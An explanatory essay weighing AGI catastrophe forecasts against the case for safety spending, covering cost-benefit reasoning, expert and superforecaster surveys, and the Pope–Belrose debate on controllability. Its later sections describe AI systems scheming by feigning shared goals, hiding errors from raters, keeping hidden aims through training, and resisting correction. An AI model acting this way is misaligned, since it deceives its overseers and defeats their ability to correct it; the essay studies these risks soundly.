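# Is the Probability of an AGI Catastrophe Low Enough to Deprioritise Safety Work?

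## What is being decided, and what would "low enough" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some want to go on to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people. Many AI scientists, including some who run those companies, think such systems could kill a large share of humanity or take control of the future away from it. Other researchers, economists and executives think this is very unlikely, and some of them conclude that AI safety deserves less money, talent or political attention. Published estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe range from far below 1% to above 50%.

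People often argue together about how likely an AGI catastrophe is and what to do given that probability. Someone can estimate the probability correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

A catastrophe here is an event that kills a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), by contrast calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. Its examples include mass unemployment and the crippling of a country's financial system, neither of which has to kill anyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or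 less interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential" mainly for extinction. The definitions matter because a 5% chance of a disaster that affects a tenth of humanity is a very different forecast from a 5% chance that everybody dies.

The literature describes four main routes to disaster. In misalignment, the most discussed, an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and resists correction because correction would interfere with those goals. In misuse, people cause harm deliberately, for instance by using an AI system to help design a pathogen. Accidents can happen without malice or unintended goals, when complex systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Gradual loss of control happens when people and institutions hand one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back. Real cases would probably mix these routes. Grey and Segerie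 treat accidents less as a separate route than as something that makes every other risk worse.

Safety work is research, testing, monitoring, security and regulation meant to make AI catastrophes less likely or less severe. It includes research into why a model deceives its users, government tests of whether a model can break into a network, and laws requiring companies to report incidents. These differ greatly in cost and may differ greatly in effectiveness, so a conclusion about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

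### Cutting, declining to expand, ranking lower

To "deprioritise" safety work can mean cutting it, for example by closing a testing body or moving researchers to other projects. It can also mean keeping current budgets but declining to expand them, or ranking safety work below other causes for money and attention. A government that ranks safety low might still raise the safety budget every year, if it raises other budgets faster.

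What counts as deprioritising also depends on current spending. The United States government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Lawless (2026), in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. An American official who refused any increase and a British official who cut the Institute's budget by four-fifths would both be deprioritising safety work. Britain would still be spending more after the cut, and the two officials could agree exactly on the probability of catastrophe.

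Some arguments for ranking safety lower hardly depend on that probability. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one, the Distraction Argument, which includes no estimate of how likely extinction is. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues doubt parts of it. They see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on both present and future harms.

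Critics often combine a claim about probability with a claim about priorities. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that the destruction of humanity by AI was very unlikely and speculative, and that concentrating on it drew attention from things that matter now. She may be right on both counts, but the first claim does not by itself establish the second. Whether the risk gets too much attention also depends on how much it gets, what that attention achieves, and how bad the disaster would be.

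### What the probability has to be multiplied by

Those considerations fit into one inequality. A piece of safety work is worth its cost when

**probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the work removes × size of the loss > cost**

The left-hand side is an expected value, the worth of each outcome multiplied by its probability. "Share removed" is the proportion of the risk that the work eliminates. If a programme cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5%, it has removed a quarter of the risk.

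Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10% of the people now alive, about 800 million. Suppose also that a $10 billion safety programme would remove 1% of that chance. Without the programme, the expected death toll is 800,000. The programme would prevent 1% of those expected deaths, or 8,000, at a cost of $1.25 million each. American regulators are generally willing to spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the programme is well worth funding by their standard.

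Now keep the probability at 1 in 1,000 and change only the share that the programme removes:

| Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Probability at which the programme just pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | $125,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1% | 8,000 | $1.25 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 800 | $12.5 million | 1 in 800 |
| 0.01% | 80 | $125 million | 1 in 80 |

The last column shows what "low enough" would mean for this programme. It varies a thousandfold without any change in how dangerous anyone thinks AI is. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 should fund the programme if it removes 1% of the risk but not if it removes 0.1%. The inputs are invented, and the figure of $10 million a life is meant for small risks, so it is somewhat doubtful when applied to 800 million deaths. A full cost-benefit model would have to improve on both, but the threshold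 would still depend on the other three terms.

An existential catastrophe would kill or disempower the living and deprive later generations of whatever they would have had. People disagree about how large that loss would be because they disagree about how much weight to give the unborn. Grey and Segerie add that nobody could learn from such a mistake and install better safeguards afterwards, which is why some researchers want to prioritise prevention even if the probability is low. But safety work can do harm beyond the money spent on it. If a safety rule delays a useful medicine by a year, the deaths of people waiting for it count against the rule.

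The inequality also gives different answers for the three decisions. Suppose the first $10 billion removes 1% of the risk, as above, and a second $10 billion would remove only another 0.05%, because the best projects are already funded. The second $10 billion would save 400 expected lives at $25 million each. By the regulators' standard, the government should then keep the programme but not double it. Ranking the programme means comparing it with other uses of the money. If a health programme could save lives at $10,000 each, it would do more than a hundred times as much good per dollar as even the first $10 billion, unless the loss from an AI catastrophe includes much more than the deaths of people now living.

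### Risk with safety work and risk without it

Forecasters who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe normally do so for the world they expect to see, in which companies test their models, governments run safety institutes, and researchers find flaws, some of which engineers fix. They may well expect this work to grow as the systems get stronger. Their estimates then measure the risk that remains after safety work, so they can't be used directly in the inequality, which requires the risk without that work.

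Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 5% with no safety work, and the safety work people expect to be done would remove four-fifths of that risk. A forecaster who expects that work reports 1%. If a finance minister sees the 1%, decides the danger is small, and cancels the work, the chance rises to 5%. He could make the same mistake more subtly by putting the 1% into the formula, taking four-fifths of it, and concluding that safety work reduces the risk by 0.8 percentage points, when the true reduction is 4 points.

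Nobody makes this error about aircraft. Airliners seldom crash, and part of the reason is that mechanics inspect them.

A low forecast can support cutting safety work if the forecast doesn't depend on that work being done. A forecaster might think that AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity, or that it will be easy to control with the ordinary engineering that any commercial product needs. In either case, safety work would barely reduce the risk. The reasoning behind a low forecast therefore matters at least as much as the number when deciding whether to cut safety work.

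What counts as "without" depends on who is deciding. A government considering whether to close its testing institute should imagine the world without that institute, rather than a world with no safety work at all, since companies would still do some for commercial reasons. A high forecast is not enough to justify funding, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% may also think that nothing can be done about it.

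### The decision in public life

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement is about how to rank the risk and gives no probability, so a signatory could have thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%. It shows that serious people were worried, but is little help in deciding how worried anyone else should be.

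Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it that October in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told the public not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but he still considered the risk worth raising in the speech.

The American position at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 was very different. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Near the end of the speech he added that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but that "focus matters". World leaders had begun these meetings to discuss AI safety after ChatGPT arrived, but by the Paris summit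 safety was becoming a lower priority, Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR.

Vance argued in that speech that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off, which is a point about cost. He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, the rules may serve the company instead of the public. If so, they would remove little risk for what they cost. He did not claim that catastrophe was improbable, and both points could be sound at almost any probability of disaster, though the higher the probability, the greater the cost needed to outweigh it.

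By September 2026 Vance had come closer to a claim about likelihood. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he dismissed fears of a machine seizing nuclear weapons and unleashing killer robots, but warned that the most powerful models already pose significant cybersecurity risks. Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) reports that he rejected those calls the same month and described the companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse". Lawless reported that President Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails, though ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that Trump also insisted he was not playing down the risk.

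Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, took the opposite view on November 30, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists what he wants from the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. It also mentions another £500 million in the Budget. That money is for AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of advanced models, so only part of it is aimed at catastrophe.

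Burnham gave no probability either. He mentioned a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had enabled. The attack is evidence of misuse, but it is little help in judging whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligence. His evidence for that risk was a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff are "highly uncertain" but believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Institute also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham takes this as a reason to do more, but a sceptic could doubt that more money for today's techniques would remove much of the risk, and ask what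 better ones would cost.

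## How likely do AI researchers and forecasters think a catastrophe is?

The median AI expert puts the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, answer the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave in 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026.

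The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the 2% and 10% figures from its ninth survey wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. In the rapid case, the same experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

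None of these figures include the chance that an AI takes permanent control of the world but leaves everyone alive, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

The same people gave much higher estimates when the threshold was lower. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster said 70%. In late 2025 another group of researchers questioned 272 international experts over three rounds. *New paper*, the post announcing the results, reports a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. However, a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The 10% can't be directly compared with the panel's 0.08%, because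 the two groups of experts answered different questions.

### Is progress slow or rapid?

In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' estimate of the risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk is higher because faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a very large one happened.

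By late 2026, AI's cognitive abilities looked much closer to the rapid scenario than to the slow one, and "capable assistant" was a poor description of a system that could solve problems the best mathematicians could not. In September, AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open problems in mathematics, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important ones. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had also reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems.

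AI is also speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That estimate was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

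Proving theorems is not evidence for the physical half, such as a robot's ability to repair a roof. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, so it would be premature to say the rapid scenario has arrived. Still, the 1%, 5% and 10% now deserve more weight than the panelists probably gave them. In the wave that ended in May, experts who imagined AGI arriving this century gave a median date of 2050.

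How much more weight to give the rapid scenario is a matter of judgement. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world best matched that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed out that a share of panelists is not a probability, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If we treat the 23% as a probability anyway, and count every other future as slow, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 70% gives 7.6%.

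### The tournament of 2022

The institute had asked a very similar question four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries swap those two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about an AI catastrophe, so 80 cannot be their total. Most of the experts worked on nuclear, biological or climate risks, and only about 30 specialised in AI.

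Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world. The organisers therefore paid people for persuasive arguments and for guessing what other participants would say, as well as for getting short-range questions right. The catastrophe question used the same 10% threshold as the 2026 panel, so the medians can go side by side:

| Chance that AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
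|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters put its probability by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. The 3% figure is the median of 29 experts' estimates, though people often quote it as the view of AI experts in general.

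The 2022 superforecasters' estimate for 2100 is very close to the 2026 estimate for slow AI progress, and the 2022 AI experts' estimate is close to the 2026 one for rapid progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) argues that the two groups disagreed mainly about what AGI would do, rather than how fast AI would improve. Most participants in both groups already expected AGI by 2100. When the organisers told superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, which is still only a third of what the AI experts gave without that assumption.

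Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants argued for four months with money on offer for changing minds.

The two groups were much closer on how to allocate money and researchers. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, so even people who thought AI had a less than 1% chance of causing extinction wanted it to get the most additional resources. When the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

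### Twenty per cent against 0.12%

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out what caused the disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them read, forecast and argue for eight weeks. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

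*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts from a group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics. During the project, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so neither figure represents the views of a wider population. The project is useful for its account of why the two groups disagreed.

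The two groups still disagreed even though the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

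The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and thought killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

Definitions account for some of the gap. In this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A rich world in which machines ruled powerless humans would not qualify. When the organisers asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. When they asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including very low human well-being, the sceptics said 30% and the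 concerned group 40%.

Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. At least some of the sceptics would therefore oppose using their forecast to justify cutting safety work.

### Asking researchers, and asking language models

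Small groups of volunteers may not be typical of the field. In a broader survey in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording includes a loss of control in which everyone survives, and it sets no deadline. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

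The mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The median describes a typical researcher's estimate. But someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right number should use the mean as their own probability, which would triple the expected loss compared with using the median.

Neither figure is reliable enough to lean on heavily. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. This is higher than the median for the broader question, which would be inconsistent if both medians described the same beliefs, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert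 surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen.

The public's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) cited an experiment in which the public's median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute replied that the effect should be smaller for experts, who had usually thought about the subject beforehand, and for superforecasters, who handle probabilities better. That is plausible, but the public's two medians differed by a factor of about 750,000, so even a much smaller effect on experts and superforecasters could matter.

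In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same survey question, five times at each reasoning setting (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

This is weak evidence about the actual risk. Language models learn from text that people have written, including the results of earlier surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or experts. Developers also train their models in how to answer sensitive questions. The 241 models have overlapping training data, so their agreement mostly reflects what was in that data. Kauk himself thinks the models are unlikely to have judged the risk independently. More expensive models, which tend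 to be more capable, gave higher figures, about 13% for a typical model at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. He suggests this might reflect some knowledge of what the models can do, but differences in training could also explain his data. This survey gives anyone who already knows the human surveys little reason to change their estimate.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to get a number is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The best-known example is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which considers the period up to 2070:

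| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power is much harder than building something that merely looks good enough to release | 40% | 21% |
| Some released systems seek power and do great damage, on the order of $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
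| Such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in several entries could produce a change of that size. If the first five entries each rise by about 15%, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, the product doubles. His calculation covers only disasters in which the AI itself seeks power, so it leaves out misuse and other risks from AI.

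*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. Humanity could ban AI research. Extremely powerful AI could have goals that do not lead it to destroy people. Or people could reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that those before it have failed.

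If each of the four ways to avoid doom has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has only a 20% chance, it is 41%. To get below 1% with equal odds throughout, each must have about a 70% chance of working. High confidence in just one can also make the probability that low. For somebody who is 99% sure that people will be able to detect and disable dangerous systems, the probability of doom is at most 1%, however unlikely the other three are to work.

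Both methods multiply conditional probabilities, so a person with consistent beliefs should get the same answer from either for the same disaster and deadline. But people don't have consistent beliefs about steps they have never seen happen, and many of their guesses tend towards 50%. The result then depends on the number of steps. Four steps at 50% each give 6%, six give 1.6% and ten give 0.1%.

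Suppose a forecaster splits a step with a 40% probability into two equally likely parts. Each part should get about 63%, because 0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.4. If the forecaster gives each part 50%, the combined estimate falls from 40% to 25%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

People can also easily forget that each step assumes the earlier ones. If AI has become extremely powerful, no government has banned it, and it has turned out to have destructive goals, then people have probably been careless or unlucky, and their systems for detecting dangerous AI may well be bad too. In the four-route calculation, suppose the first route has a 50% chance of failing, but if it fails, each of the others has an 80% chance of failing in turn. The probability of doom is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 26% instead of 6%.

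These estimates can err in either direction, depending on what they leave out. Carlsmith's six steps may describe only one route to disaster, and because he treats survival as the default, any route he left out tends to make his figure too low. *AI Survival Stories* treats destruction as the default, so its figure will tend to be too high if there are more ways to survive than the four it lists. Writing down the steps is still useful because it shows where two people disagree. If they disagree over whether the third step's probability is 40% or 4%, for example, engineers can investigate that.

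### Whose numbers deserve weight?

Some critics conclude that such estimates should not guide policy, but anyone who uses them has to choose between 0.12% and 20%.

Selection bias is a serious problem with the higher figures. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks. Large surveys reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, since only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part, and worried people may be more likely to answer. This suggests that a survey of every AI researcher might well give a lower figure than the existing surveys do.

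The worried participants may still be right, since people can join a movement because its arguments convinced them, just as most cancer researchers think cancer is dangerous. Participants also had less expertise than their labels imply. According to Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, said he had noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning among the experts he dealt with, and that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype.

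Later evidence has weakened that suspicion. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On the four about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

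Todd scored more recent forecasts in October 2026 and found the same order. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself was more bullish than most, but still predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, which seems to have been 28 years too late.

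Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%, and that most of the other medians were fairly close too. The AI Futures Project at first overestimated the pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the speed predicted in the project's scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%. The acceleration of late 2026 then surprised the project too, since less than three months earlier even its most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large at under 4%.

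The people who forecast AI progress best don't agree about the danger, so everybody else can't simply copy their view. Across all 38 questions, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical overall scores, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change.

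Forecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI progress could still be right about its danger. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The sceptics of 2023 already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If AI progress since then has made that a certainty, their estimate of catastrophe rises only from 0.12% to 0.13%. That estimate was low almost entirely because of what they thought powerful AI would do, which benchmark scores don't measure.

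But the speed of progress can change the second factor as well. The 2026 panelists gave a figure five times higher for rapid progress. Speed could matter even more for the 2023 sceptics, who saw a 30% chance of something terrible over the next thousand years, spread fairly evenly. They did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450. If that date is 2050 instead, much of what they expected in later centuries could happen in this one. Solving mathematics problems decades ahead of schedule makes a gap of several centuries harder to believe in, though it does not prove that the date has moved, since displacing humans would take more than mathematical ability.

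How far a sceptic should revise his estimate therefore depends on why it was low. The speed of AI progress since 2022 has removed a good part of the reason to expect humanity to survive because the world changes slowly, but it has done less to weaken the argument that eight billion people scattered across the planet are very hard to kill. Nor does it by itself refute those who think AI will do what people want, such as Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who put the risk at about 1%.

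## Why do some researchers expect advanced AI to be easy to control?

The AI researchers Pope and Belrose gave their 1% estimate in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They argued that even superhuman AI would be easier to control than people are, and called extinction "a tail risk worth considering". The safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) quoted much of the essay and answered it in detail in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose replied beneath the post, where the safety researchers Sam Marks and Ryan Greenblatt joined the argument.

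### Opening up the network

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers train it using gradient descent. A computer measures how badly the network did on some examples, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the result, and nudges all the weights accordingly. It repeats this a huge number of times.

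Nobody can do that to a child. Parents and teachers rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up fairly decent. Pope and Belrose argue that if such crude methods work on people, methods that adjust every weight should work better on machines. Developers also choose everything an AI sees during training. They can run the same test thousands of times and wipe the AI's memory after each run, so it can't adapt to the testers. Marks is more worried than Pope and Belrose but agrees that these are real advantages.

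Byrnes doubts the premise about children. He thinks people are mostly kind because evolution gave them drives such as compassion, and that parents deserve little of the credit. He guesses that a few hundred lines of code could describe those drives, but nobody knows what the lines are. An AI won't have the drives unless somebody builds them in or it picks them up some other way, so successful child-rearing is weak evidence about how an AI will turn out.

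Reading a model's weights is also far from understanding them. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Byrnes writes that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take him decades to explain why it didn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aircraft that pitches left in thin air could probably explain why quite soon. He sees access to the weights as a reason for hope, but finds research into what they mean discouragingly slow.

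Belrose thinks developers don't need that kind of understanding. They can cut an AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or go back to an earlier version. Gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the result. But it improves whatever score the developers choose, so they still need a way to notice bad behaviour before they can train it away.

The two sides even disagree about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Pope and Belrose regard jailbreaking as another way for people to control an AI. Marks replies that the developer tried and failed to make a model that refuses such requests. Both descriptions are accurate. A model that obeys anybody is less likely to seize power for itself but more likely to help a criminal, so jailbreaks suggest that we should worry less about misalignment and more about misuse.

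### Can a hidden aim survive training?

Suppose an AI secretly plans to kill people and behaves well until it gets the chance. Pope and Belrose argue that gradient descent would tend to destroy the plan. The parts of the network that hold the plan could instead help with the task the AI is being trained on, so training would gradually repurpose them.

A formula makes it easier to see what this depends on. Each training step replaces a weight *w* with

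**w − η × ∂L/∂w**

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the network did, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* rises. The Greek letter η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a hidden aim makes the AI do worse in training, this derivative is not zero for the weights involved, and training weakens the aim. If the AI would behave in exactly the same way without the aim, the derivative is zero unless a small change would make those weights useful for something else. So the argument holds if hidden aims are costly to keep, and fails if they are nearly free.

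Byrnes points out that people can keep a secret wish for years without their brains erasing it, but he suspects this is because brains learn by a cruder method than gradient descent. Marks accepts that gradient descent makes it harder for an AI to keep thoughts that don't help it in training.

Marks is more concerned that developers will reward the wrong thing. People who rate an AI's answers reward the ones that look good to them. If the AI can get a higher rating by hiding an error than by doing the work properly, training will make it better at hiding errors, even though gradient descent can adjust every weight. An AI might also come to want a high rating rather than a satisfied person, since the two nearly always occur together in training. He fears that either problem could appear suddenly, because an AI gains nothing by trying to trick its overseers until it is clever enough to succeed.

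### Counting the goals that fit

Many people who expect AI to deceive its developers rely on a counting argument. In the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an X is much more likely than a Y if there are many more Xs than Ys and no strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith applied this to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. Far more goals would give an AI a reason to pretend than would lead it to do honestly what its developers want. Since either sort of AI would do well in training, Carlsmith argued that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

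Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, parodied the counting argument by applying it to a network that researchers had trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network was trained on only 992 examples. Each of the other 99,999,008 pairs could get any of 19,999 answers, so there are 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008 ways to get the examples right. Nearly all of those ways get nearly every new sum wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will memorise its examples and fail on other sums, which engineers call overfitting. In fact, such networks do well on sums they haven't seen.

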